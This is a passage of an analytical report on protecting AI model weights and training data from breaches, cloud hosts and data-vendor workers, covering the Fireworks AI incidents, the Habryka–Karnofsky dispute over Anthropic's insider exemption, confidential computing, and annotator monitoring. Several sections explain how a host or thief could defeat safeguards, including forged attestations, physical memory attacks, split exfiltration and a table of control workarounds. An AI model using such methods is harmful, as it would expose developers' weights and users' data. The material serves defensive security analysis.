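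Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Someone had used its internal login details to get into a limited number of customer accounts, where they could read API keys and other secrets that customers had stored for testing models. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. A month later it corrected this, saying it had also found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a "limited set of accounts", according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

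The Fireworks AI breach affected some model weights. *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's account (David, 2026), describes them as "incomplete model weights", and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), calls them unfinished. Neither source names the customers who owned the weights or links the weights to a leading AI developer. Fireworks reported an "impact" on the weights, which does not necessarily mean that the intruders copied them. Neither this case nor the unauthorised use of Mythos is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights from a partner.

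How much the customers lost depends partly on what "incomplete" means. Training improves a model gradually, so a copy from near the end of training may be almost as good as the finished model. But half of a file would probably be of little use to the intruders.

Fireworks blames the first breach on a criminal group that makes money from "LLMjacking", which means using or reselling other people's access to AI models and leaving them with the bill. Google's investigators have seen such attacks run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The attackers may not have been looking for weights, because a working API key is worth more to them than a file they would need expensive computers to run.

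Access keys that customers had given Fireworks led to more visible damage than the loss of unfinished models. In *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor reports that its investigation found the attacker had obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. According to David, the key opened a store of records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, and some of those records contained login details that nobody had removed. David also reports that on 29 October a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours through Cursor's marketplace, where even programmers who had never heard of Fireworks could have installed it.

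Uber also lost data through an outside provider, which journalists identified as Fireworks. The intruder used the provider's valid login details to read information about drivers' licences, and Uber's alerts never went off. TechRadar's figures for three states add up to 7,870 drivers, and there may be more elsewhere. David notes that the companies all point to Fireworks, but that none has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

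Notion's experience with its host, Fireworks, shows how much a customer depends on its host to find out what it has lost. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks the day after that. Two days later Fireworks told Notion that customers' data might be involved after all, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

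Notion then examined a copy of the affected data from Fireworks and found transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. The originals had been deleted, but too late to protect the chats. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the chats had no label showing who had written them.

The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day they used it to reach those machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the attackers got into tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data. Even customers who had carefully checked Fireworks's own security could lose data through a cloud company they had no contract with.

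## Can a developer protect its weights from the cloud company that runs them?

Encryption and access controls can protect weights from thieves who break into a cloud company, and from most of its employees. They are much less effective against the company itself, because it owns the buildings, machines and network, and its chips need the weights in readable form to run the model.

Anthropic contained the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview by data vendors' contractors within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's own account. If a cloud company had kept a copy of the weights, Anthropic couldn't contain that company's use of the model in the same way.

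### Which companies host the weights?

In October 2023 OpenAI said that only it and Microsoft held its unreleased weights. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had also agreed to buy computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Such contracts don't show which models run where, but each new supplier probably holds some of OpenAI's weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, so it doesn't have to protect them from an outside host there. But it also offers versions that customers can install on their own premises, even without an internet connection.

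Some weights are at government sites. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Anthropic supplies a version of Claude called Claude Gov through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need a security clearance and an approved network. Anthropic said in February that it didn't monitor what they did with the model. Such a site may be better guarded than a commercial data centre, but the developer can see less of what happens there.

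### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, accused Anthropic in November 2025 of probably breaking its own rules on weight security. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the RSP, models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons need a set of protections called ASL-3. Habryka argued as follows:

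1. Anthropic promised to make ASL-3 weights "highly protected" against most attackers, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named corporate espionage teams among them.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations and could have such teams. The policy did not exempt them.
3. Customers can buy Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
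4. With the backing of a senior executive, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine in one of those data centres, for instance by altering the access records.
5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights while the machine was running the model.
6. Anthropic's weights are therefore not highly protected against all corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic has broken its promise.

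The policy did exempt about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to develop new kinds of attack. Habryka didn't think this exemption covered the hosts, because they wouldn't need a new kind of attack if they could open the machine, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations.

His evidence for the location of the weights is indirect. A cloud company can sell a model in one region and forward the requests to computers elsewhere, so a long list of regions doesn't prove that each one has a copy. But the argument requires only one poorly protected data centre, and it seems likely that Anthropic's hosts had at least one.

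Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a host could not extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered by email that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern.

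That answer does not establish whether the attack would work. If a host's staff count as insiders, Anthropic can keep its promise even if it cannot stop them.

### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 change as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Afterwards it excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. But Anthropic did not define the word "insider".

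Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, read "insider" broadly. He cited a definition by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. They are hard to stop, and the company already has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. Karnofsky also said his main concern at current capability levels was terrorists, alone or in small groups. A theft by executives at a cloud company would add little to that risk.

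Habryka thought "insider" meant an Anthropic employee or, at most, an Anthropic contractor. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and expected most of the people covered to be inside Anthropic.

Anthropic's stated reason for the change favours Habryka's reading. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the exclusion partly by "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". It doesn't mention partners' staff, and the reasoning would be weaker if the exclusion also covered staff at three of the world's largest companies. RAND's study of weight security is less helpful because, according to one participant in the discussion who searched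 it, it gives company employees as an example of insiders, so the term could include other people.

Karnofsky then conceded that he had associated sophisticated insiders with people authorised to access the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. On his reading, a data-centre manager who can reach a machine but has no permission to see the weights is not exempt, so Anthropic has promised to stop that manager. The remaining dispute is whether it is technically able to.

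Karnofsky guessed that people in this position would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, while Habryka thought many of them could do it. Neither was confident, and neither had a test to support his view.

Another participant raised a problem unrelated to cloud companies. Criminals often break in by hijacking an employee's account. Anthropic can reduce this risk by requiring a second employee to approve access. But if the policy excludes every employee with access to the relevant systems, it is unclear whether Anthropic promises to stop a criminal who uses one of their accounts.

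### Would a host try to steal the weights?

Habryka thought a theft unlikely. He put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%. He offered no data for either guess. No such theft has been publicly confirmed since, but that is little help in judging the 6% estimate, because there would probably have been no theft whether or not the estimate was right, and a successful thief would keep quiet.

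The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and that the executives responsible could go to prison. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights raises Microsoft's chance of having the best model by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 10% of 30%, or 3% of the company's value. The theft would pay if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value, since a 10% chance of losing 30% is an expected loss of 3%.

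The calculation leaves out the risk to the people giving the order, who could go to prison for a gain that went mostly to shareholders. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. But a cloud company also has customers in every industry, and many might leave if they learned that it had stolen from one of them.

A low probability of an attack doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because it had listed the kinds of attacker it would stop without limiting the list to those likely to try. The low probability is a reason to change the promise rather than spend a fortune on meeting it. Habryka suggested exempting the major hosts, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it.

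### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version took effect on 8 July. It no longer includes detailed lists of required controls for each safety level, which Anthropic had found too rigid. The company now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and describing them in regular Risk Reports.

In the February report, Anthropic still aimed to protect weights from corporate espionage but not from sophisticated insiders, defined as before. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer, but neither the report nor the current policy makes clear whether a host's staff count as insiders. Anthropic also does not aim to protect weights from state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it.

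For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4, a security level meant to withstand most operations by leading state-backed groups. This would apply, for example, to a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The company says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because competitors might not follow.

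If AI could automate the work of leading research teams, Anthropic would want developers to protect their weights even from the most capable states. But companies that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat each other as potential thieves, so Anthropic could trust Google to host its weights even though Google builds competing models.

By August 2026 Anthropic expected protection to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Weights also become more tempting to steal as developers block other ways of copying a model, such as distillation. Anthropic said that no leading developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software flaws.

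### How an encrypted file reaches the chip

A developer can encrypt the stored weights, which is called encryption at rest, so that someone who steals a disk but not the key gets nothing useful. But a chip can't practically run a large model on encrypted weights, so the key has to reach the machine at some point. If the host's key service holds the key, the developer depends on the host to release it only when it should.

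Confidential computing gives the developer more control. The processor keeps data in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Before sending the key, the developer uses remote attestation to check what is running there. The details vary between products, but a typical system works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads the file to the host and keeps the key on a server of its own.
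2. The host starts a machine with a protected memory area. The processor encrypts whatever it writes there.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded into that area. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software.
4. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number. The processor returns it together with the hash, signed with a secret key that belongs to that processor. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
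5. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved software. It checks the AI chip in a similar way.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
7. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the AI chip, which uses them to calculate answers.

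If an administrator at the host adds a line of code that saves the weights to an ordinary disk, the hash changes and the key server does not send the key, so the administrator has only an encrypted file.

Attestation doesn't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that lets someone read them. It also normally can't show the developer where the machine is or who has physical access to it. The developer has to trust whoever issued the certificate, too. Google and Amazon design some of the AI chips they rent out, so on those chips the company vouching for the hardware may also be the company the developer wants protection from.

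In the LessWrong discussion, one participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. The participant argued that Habryka was confusing physical proximity with access, since an executive who walks up to a machine still can't log in to it.

This is good evidence that a curious technician would fail, but weaker evidence that Amazon's leadership would, because Amazon designs Nitro and writes its updates. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to guarantee security against physical attack, and took it as a sign that Anthropic's hosts didn't yet meet that standard. His suspicion is reasonable, but a list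 of recommended measures doesn't show which ones a particular host has adopted.

### What physical access changes

Academic research published in 2025 supports Habryka's point about hardware. Papers including Battering RAM and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat confidential-computing protections in Intel and AMD processors. Both manufacturers regard such attacks as outside what the products are designed to stop.

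A developer can rely on confidential computing mainly to protect against software attacks, including those by the host's remote administrators. Encrypted memory isn't guaranteed to stop someone who owns the machine and has unsupervised physical access to it.

Forged attestations could do even more damage. An attacker who obtains the secret key that a processor uses to sign its attestations can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the developer's key server would then send it the decryption key. A developer can limit the danger by accepting attestations only from particular processors in buildings it has inspected, but it then depends on guards, cameras and visitor records again. At a rented data centre, the host usually provides all of these. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or visitor records that the host couldn't alter.

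The researchers attacked the memory of the main processor and did not steal a leading model's weights. A running model's weights are mostly in the memory of the AI chips, which may be harder to reach. The results show that the guarantee has a gap, but not how easily a host could use that gap to steal a model of several terabytes.

Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, lists this as one of several candidate projects in February 2026. The company chose two others: a small prototype of a highly secure research environment, and a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Such a check could reveal tampering but wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

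### Limits on outgoing data

Another defence is to let the machines that hold the weights send out only a little data at a time. The time a thief needs is

time = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second.

A 1 TB file takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. If the developer allows only 10 GB to leave per day, the same file takes 100 days.

| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 GB per day |
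|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights at 4 bits (35 GB) | 28 seconds | 3.5 days |
| One trillion weights at 4 bits (500 GB) | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 50 days |
| One trillion weights at 8 bits (1 TB) | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 100 days |
| Three trillion weights at 8 bits (3 TB) | 40 minutes | 300 days |

Anthropic uses such limits for its "multi-terabyte" weights. It says they make theft slower and easier to detect, but does not claim that they prevent it. A limit of 10 GB per day gives the security team over three months to notice the theft of a 1 TB file, but this only helps if someone is monitoring.

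The limit has to apply to the total data sent by all the machines. If each of 100 servers may send 10 GB per day, a thief who controls them all can take a different hundredth of the one-terabyte file from each and have the whole file in one day.

A low overall limit on outgoing data is hard to apply to a busy public service. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so 10 GB holds roughly 2.5 billion tokens. A service that wrote a trillion tokens per day would send out about 4 TB of text, and a thief who hid 10 GB of weights in it would add only 0.25% to the traffic. Strict limits therefore suit storage systems and research computers better than machines that answer the public. On those public machines, the developer would also need to check that the outgoing data is really the model's answers. Anthropic's method for tracing answers to a set of weights might help, though the company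 built it to detect tampering.

None of this stops a host that controls the network. The limit is a setting on equipment the host owns, so the host can change the setting or connect another cable. It could also copy the weights to a drive and carry it out of the building, which uses no bandwidth. The developer could install its own equipment to enforce the limit, but that would cover only the cables attached to it.

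Many of Anthropic's other controls have the same weakness, because the company designed them to stop hackers and its own employees. In February it described ten notable controls. The table assesses how several of them would work against a host, based on Anthropic's short descriptions.

| Control | Whom it stops | How a host could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | A hacker copying a large file | Change the network or carry out a drive |
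| Approval by a second employee | A single dishonest or hacked employee | Open the machine without asking Anthropic |
| Approved devices and hardware security keys | A thief with a stolen password | Reach the machine without logging in as Anthropic |
| Rules against saving weights outside approved storage | A hacker or careless employee using normal cloud tools | Turn off the rules, which the cloud's own software enforces |
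| Central monitoring | Anyone whose actions leave a record | Leave its own actions out of the records |

A host that worked around these controls would still risk getting caught. Each workaround needs the help of several people, any of whom could report it, and some workarounds would interrupt the service in ways Anthropic might notice. The controls also matter if a criminal breaks into a host, which is much more likely. In that case, the host wants the network limits and monitoring to work, so the criminal has to get past them.

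### How many hosts, and how many copies?

At SL3, one of RAND's security levels, suppliers have to be about as secure as the developer. A developer that keeps its weights with four cloud companies therefore can't claim SL3 if any one of them falls short. Habryka made a similar point about Microsoft. He believed its data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's, so adding it as a host could expose Claude's weights to many more attackers, but he said he was "really not confident" of this.

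RAND also urged developers in 2024 to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and to reduce the number of people with access. This conflicts with serving millions of customers, which requires many copies. A server with eight AI chips of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of memory, enough for one copy of a 1 TB weights file. A developer using a hypothetical 100,000 such chips to answer customers would have 12,500 copies in use at once.

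Confidential computing, which RAND also recommended, reduces the conflict. An encrypted copy is of little use without the key, so the number of machines that can decrypt the weights matters more than the number of copies. The developer could let every host store the encrypted file but release keys only to the data centers with the best physical security. Customers far from those data centers would get slightly slower answers, and the developer would have less spare capacity if one of them lost power.

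At SL4 the developer also has to consider that a foreign government might recruit a technician at one of its hosts. In that case, the host's staff vetting and a rule that nobody may work alone on a machine with weights matter more than the host's good intentions.

For SL5, RAND recommended physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. It also called for special hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's outputs, and for completely isolated networks for training and research. A developer would struggle to meet these conditions in an ordinary rented data centre, where other customers and the host's staff use the same buildings and network.

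In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less work on the physical security these environments would need. On 19 October it also added data-centre security to a set of goals due by July 2027, because it was building more of its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which run without a cloud company's usual software layer.

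If Anthropic moved the weights into its own buildings, executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft would no longer be able to order a theft. But Anthropic would have to vet the guards, technicians and builders itself, and it has much less experience of this than the companies it now rents from.

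## What can a data vendor do to limit what its workers can leak?

A vendor can use fairly ordinary office technology to stop annotators from copying thousands of conversations at once. Stopping them from photographing a screen is much harder, and nothing stops them from remembering what they read. Most controls also slow the work, raise its price or exclude some of the people who could do it.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a vendor's 1,000 annotators spend ten weeks rating a chatbot's answers to real users' prompts. Each conversation takes 16 minutes to rate, so each annotator rates 30 in an eight-hour day and 1,500 over the project, for a total of 1.5 million. At first, the conversations and a ten-page guideline are in a folder that anyone with the link can open, as with Scale AI's project documents. The vendor then adds six controls, one at a time. The table assumes that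 every control works as intended.

| Control the vendor adds | Conversations one dishonest annotator could take | How much of the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 1.5 million, even years later | All of it |
| Named accounts with strong login | All 1.5 million, but the vendor has a record of it | All of it |
| Access that ends with the project | All 1.5 million, but only during the project | All of it |
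| Remote desktop that blocks downloads | About 1,500, one photograph at a time | All of it, in ten photographs |
| Supervised room without phones | The few they remember | The gist |
| Split tasks | The few they remember | The gist of one part |
| Hidden marks | No change | No change, but the vendor may be able to trace an exact quotation |

### Accounts, expiry dates and remote desktops

A vendor can give each annotator a named account, protected by something harder to steal than a password, such as a passkey. A passkey is a secret stored on the person's phone or computer that works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect it. Strangers who find a link to a data folder then can't open it. The vendor also gets a record of who opened what, and can close an account that is used to open 40,000 conversations in one night. Most recent phones support passkeys, so the main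 extra work is helping people who lose theirs.

An account's owner can still rent it out, and many of the traders AlgorithmWatch met were offering to do so. A passkey makes renting less convenient, but the owner can log in and then let the renter control the computer from another country.

Revoking access when annotators leave a project matters most when turnover is high. If 100 of the 1,000 annotators leave each week, and the vendor replaces them without revoking their access, then after ten weeks 1,000 former annotators can still open the folder, as many as currently work on the project. The vendor can prevent this by making access expire every Friday unless a manager renews it. This costs little, but an annotator locked out by mistake may lose pay until someone restores access. Expiry also doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

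With a remote desktop, the annotator works on a computer in a data centre. Their own computer only displays that machine's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The vendor can turn off copying, printing and file transfers between the two machines, and show each annotator only the conversation they are rating. This leaves no files to steal on 1,000 home laptops, although malicious software on a laptop could still record the screen.

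This protects users' conversations much better than it protects the guideline. An annotator with a phone can photograph 30 conversations in a day, which is serious for those 30 users but a small fraction of the 1.5 million. Photographing all ten pages of the guideline takes a minute. The vendor can block public chatbots on the remote desktop, but many chatbots can read photographs, so an annotator can still get help by photographing the task.

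If the remote desktop costs $40 a month per person, it adds 0.5% to the wage bill for an annotator who earns $8,000 a month (160 hours at $50). The delay between a click and its effect may cost more. If it slows the work by 5%, the vendor pays an extra $400 a month for the same output. Blocking websites can also make the ratings worse, because an annotator checking a medical answer needs to look things up. The vendor can allow a list of reliable sites, but someone has to maintain it.

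A vendor could also give workers an official help channel. The freelancers who posted the Roomba images were stuck on a task and wanted advice. If workers can ask a supervisor on the remote desktop and get paid for the time, they have less reason to ask strangers on Facebook.

### A room without phones

A vendor can have annotators leave their phones in lockers and work at its computers in a supervised room. This stops most photographs and keeps relatives and flatmates from seeing the screen. It also makes it much harder for annotators to rent out their accounts, because a guard can compare each person's face with an identity card at the door. The vendor then doesn't need to store repeated face scans.

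Annotators can still describe what they read when they get home. Someone who memorised one rule a day could write out a 30-rule guideline after 30 working days. Small cameras are also hard to keep out, because smart glasses can look much like ordinary glasses, which the vendor can't ban. The supervisors also have to be trustworthy.

If a desk in a secure room and a share of a supervisor's time cost $500 a month, they add about 42% to the cost of an annotator who earns $1,200 a month, but only 6% to the cost of a specialist who earns $8,000. However, highly paid specialists are the hardest to bring into a secure room. A vendor that recruits worldwide might find 50 Portuguese-speaking cardiologists, but they probably wouldn't all live within commuting distance of one office.

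### Splitting the task

Splitting the work is the only one of the six controls that limits what an annotator can remember. The vendor can spread one user's conversations across several annotators, so that none of them learns enough to identify the user. It can also split the guideline, so that one annotator rates accuracy, another rates tone, and each sees only the rules for their part.

Splitting the guideline among annotators takes more total working time because each of them has to read the conversation. Suppose an annotator needs 6 minutes to read a conversation and its answers, and 2 minutes to judge each of five criteria. One person needs 16 minutes. Five people judging one criterion each need 5 × (6 + 2) = 40 minutes in total, two and a half times as much. Two people, one judging three criteria and the other judging two, need 22 minutes in total.

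A vendor that splits the guideline among five workers to protect the developer's secrets also exposes more of the user's, because five strangers read the conversation instead of one. Quality may suffer as well, since a worker who sees only the rules on tone can't decide whether a friendly answer with a mistake is better than a curt but correct one.

Annotators can also put the parts back together, because people on the same project often share a chat channel and someone who rents several accounts may receive several parts. Managers and quality reviewers usually need to see everything, so the vendor should keep that group small and vet it most carefully.

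### Marks that trace a leak

A vendor can give each annotator a slightly different copy of the guidelines. If ten places in the text each have two possible wordings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough for 1,000 people. If an exact copy appears online, the vendor can identify whose copy it was by checking the wording against its record of who received each version.

A short excerpt is harder to trace. If it contains only four of the ten places, it fits one annotator in 16, or about 63 of the 1,000. If the document had 20 places, the same excerpt would contain about eight and fit about four people. The vendor can also put a faint pattern behind the text on each screen, which a photograph of the screen may capture.

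A leak carries no mark if the annotator describes the guideline in their own words, and two annotators who compare their copies can spot the differences. Like a watermark in model weights, a mark identifies the copy that leaked but not the person who leaked it. Someone else may have rented the annotator's account, or a colleague may have photographed their screen, so the vendor should look for other evidence before it fires or sues anyone.

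Marks are inexpensive, but they can interfere with the work. Changing the wording of a rule may change how annotators apply it, so marks are safer in examples or spacing. The vendor shouldn't alter users' prompts at all, because annotators are rating answers to the exact words.

### RAND's study of know-how

Experts whom RAND consulted about protecting know-how also focused mostly on human weaknesses. RAND's July 2026 study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, including ways of selecting training data and of improving a model after its main training. The study excludes raw datasets and model weights, so its findings apply better to guidelines that reveal such techniques than to users' conversations.

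RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten contributed separately. Their backgrounds were in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. Before the workshop, they assessed how capable different attackers are and how well five levels of security would work. RAND's researchers followed up with interviews, searched the literature, and asked for comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

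For each method of attack, the experts answered yes or no to whether it was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and whether a defender could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then subtracted the defence score from the attacker score to find where a security level was too weak or too strong. A high feasibility score therefore means that many experts considered an attack feasible, not that such attacks happen often.

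The study lists 44 methods in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier study of weights, but six are new:

- approaching former employees
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- looking over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives information away.

The experts rated human routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, such as an amateur with several days and $1,000. These routes include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, and employees saying too much at a conference or a party. Stolen login details, badly configured systems and attacks through software suppliers also scored highly for every class of attacker. The cases at data vendors fit this ranking fairly well. They involved open documents at Scale AI and Surge AI, and malicious code in LiteLLM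 at Mercor.

RAND wrote the study for AI developers, which interview and vet the people they hire. A spy could probably join a freelance platform more easily. A platform with hundreds of thousands of workers can't know each of them well, and it may only require an identity check and a test.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and computer systems so that few people know the whole. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI can leak in a short conversation, so as well as guarding its most obvious assets, a developer has to reduce the number of people who know a complete idea and the number of places where it exists.

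Compartmentalisation reduces how much leaks, but not the chance that something leaks. If 1,000 annotators have the whole guideline and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that it leaks is 63%, as in the LLaMA example. If the vendor instead divides it into ten equal parts and gives each part to 100 people, the chance that at least one part leaks is still 63%. But each part has only a 9.5% chance of leaking (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so on average the developer loses 9.5% of the guideline instead of 63%.

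The study defines five levels of protection for know-how (ISL1 to ISL5), which build on RAND's levels for model weights. The first two are largely good ordinary security. ISL3 is meant to withstand dishonest insiders and organised criminals, and requires a formal system for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, separate networks and checks on the supply chain. Because the levels build on RAND's, the earlier rule that suppliers should be about as secure as the developer also applies.

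ISL4 and ISL5 are for know-how that foreign governments might try to steal. At these levels, a developer would need isolated facilities, staff vetting to government standards, a compartmentalised supply chain, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Freelancers working from home could hardly meet these conditions, so a developer that wanted this much protection for a guideline would have to withhold it from them.

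RAND does not rank the measures within a level or decide which ideas deserve protection. For most vendors, it makes sense to start with named accounts and expiry dates, since they cost little and close the gaps that have already caused leaks.

### What monitoring costs the workers

Vendors also monitor their annotators, partly to make up for the lack of a supervised room. Such monitoring is common in online work. In a survey by two EU bodies, three-quarters of online platform workers said their time was constantly tracked, two-thirds said their communications were monitored, and half said their screens were watched, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

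*Surveillance at Scale*, a study of Scale AI's Outlier platform published on 15 October 2026, is the most detailed account of how this works in AI training. It was written by members of DiPLab, a Paris research group that studies the work behind AI, and Reversing.Works, a collective that reverse-engineers the software of gig-work platforms. The lead author, the sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec, interviewed 35 Outlier workers in 12 European countries. The workers also shared records of the data their computers sent while they worked, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*.

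*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that researchers identified 16 tracking tools. The legal complaints that followed put the number at up to 19. One tool, FullStory, records keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements in enough detail to reconstruct the session almost as a video. One worker told La Nación that she had scanned her face for the identity-checking company Persona seven or eight times in two years, and that nobody had explained how it used the scans.

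The study also found that the tools sent data to other companies without proper notice or valid consent. According to Carrer, the recipients included social networks and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI disputes the claims and says it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and protect confidential information.

Thirty-five people are too few to show what a typical Outlier worker earns or thinks. The technical findings are stronger, because a tracker built into a website normally loads for everyone who opens the same page. But they don't show what a company did with the data it received. Simone Robutti of Reversing.Works said FullStory could in theory match a worker's activity on Outlier with visits to other sites, but that the team had no way to prove it did.

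AI developers should worry about these trackers as well, since a list of the pages a worker visits might reveal a project's name or timing. Clubic quotes a lawyer at noyb, the group behind the complaints, asking why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on. A developer that hides its name from annotators has reason to ask its vendor the same question.

Ordinary monitoring software has similar problems. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine popular products, including Hubstaff and Time Doctor 2, and found that all of them passed workers' names and email addresses to outsiders. Activity data went to more than 145 web domains, according to Dagens PS's *Så övervakas du*, and employers rarely seemed to know.

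Outlier uses a separate system to take screenshots, only on some projects. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Outlier deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep screen video for 90 days. Automatic checks can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. Many of the people in the French study got 70% to 100% of their income from the platform, so refusing would be costly for them.

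Regular screenshots are better at catching repeated leaks than single ones. If an annotator opens a chatbot for five seconds, a screenshot taken once a minute has a 1 in 12 chance of showing it. If the annotator does this on all 30 tasks in a day, there is a 93% chance that at least one screenshot will show the chatbot. Someone who copies a guideline once will probably not be caught, and screenshots can't show that someone photographed the screen with a phone.

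Storing the screenshots also undoes part of the protection the remote desktop provides. At one screenshot a minute, 1,000 full-time annotators produce 2.4 million a week, covering 150,000 conversations. A hacker who obtained a week's screenshots could read a hundred times as many conversations as one annotator could photograph in ten weeks. If the vendor kept the screenshots for a year instead of a week, it would hold about 125 million. Plaintiffs say the Mercor breach exposed screenshots of this kind.

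A vendor can get much of the benefit of screen recording with less risk by recording which programs are open instead of what they show, or by blanking out the task window. It can also delete passport scans after checking them and keep only a note of the result, since a stolen note that someone passed a background check does far less harm than the stolen documents would.

Vendors also weaken their own controls through the way they pay. Workers usually had to finish Outlier tasks in about 20 minutes and got half the pay if they took longer, according to Carrer. The Straits Times reports that Le Bonniec, citing his interviews, said Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves just over seven minutes per task, even without sleep. Such a bonus gives workers a reason to use a chatbot or share an account, which the monitoring is supposed to prevent.

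### Freelancers, managed offices and in-house staff

A developer can also choose who does the work. There seem to be no public figures on how often each staffing arrangement leads to leaks, so the comparison below is based on individual cases and on what each arrangement makes possible.

| Who does the work | Security | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
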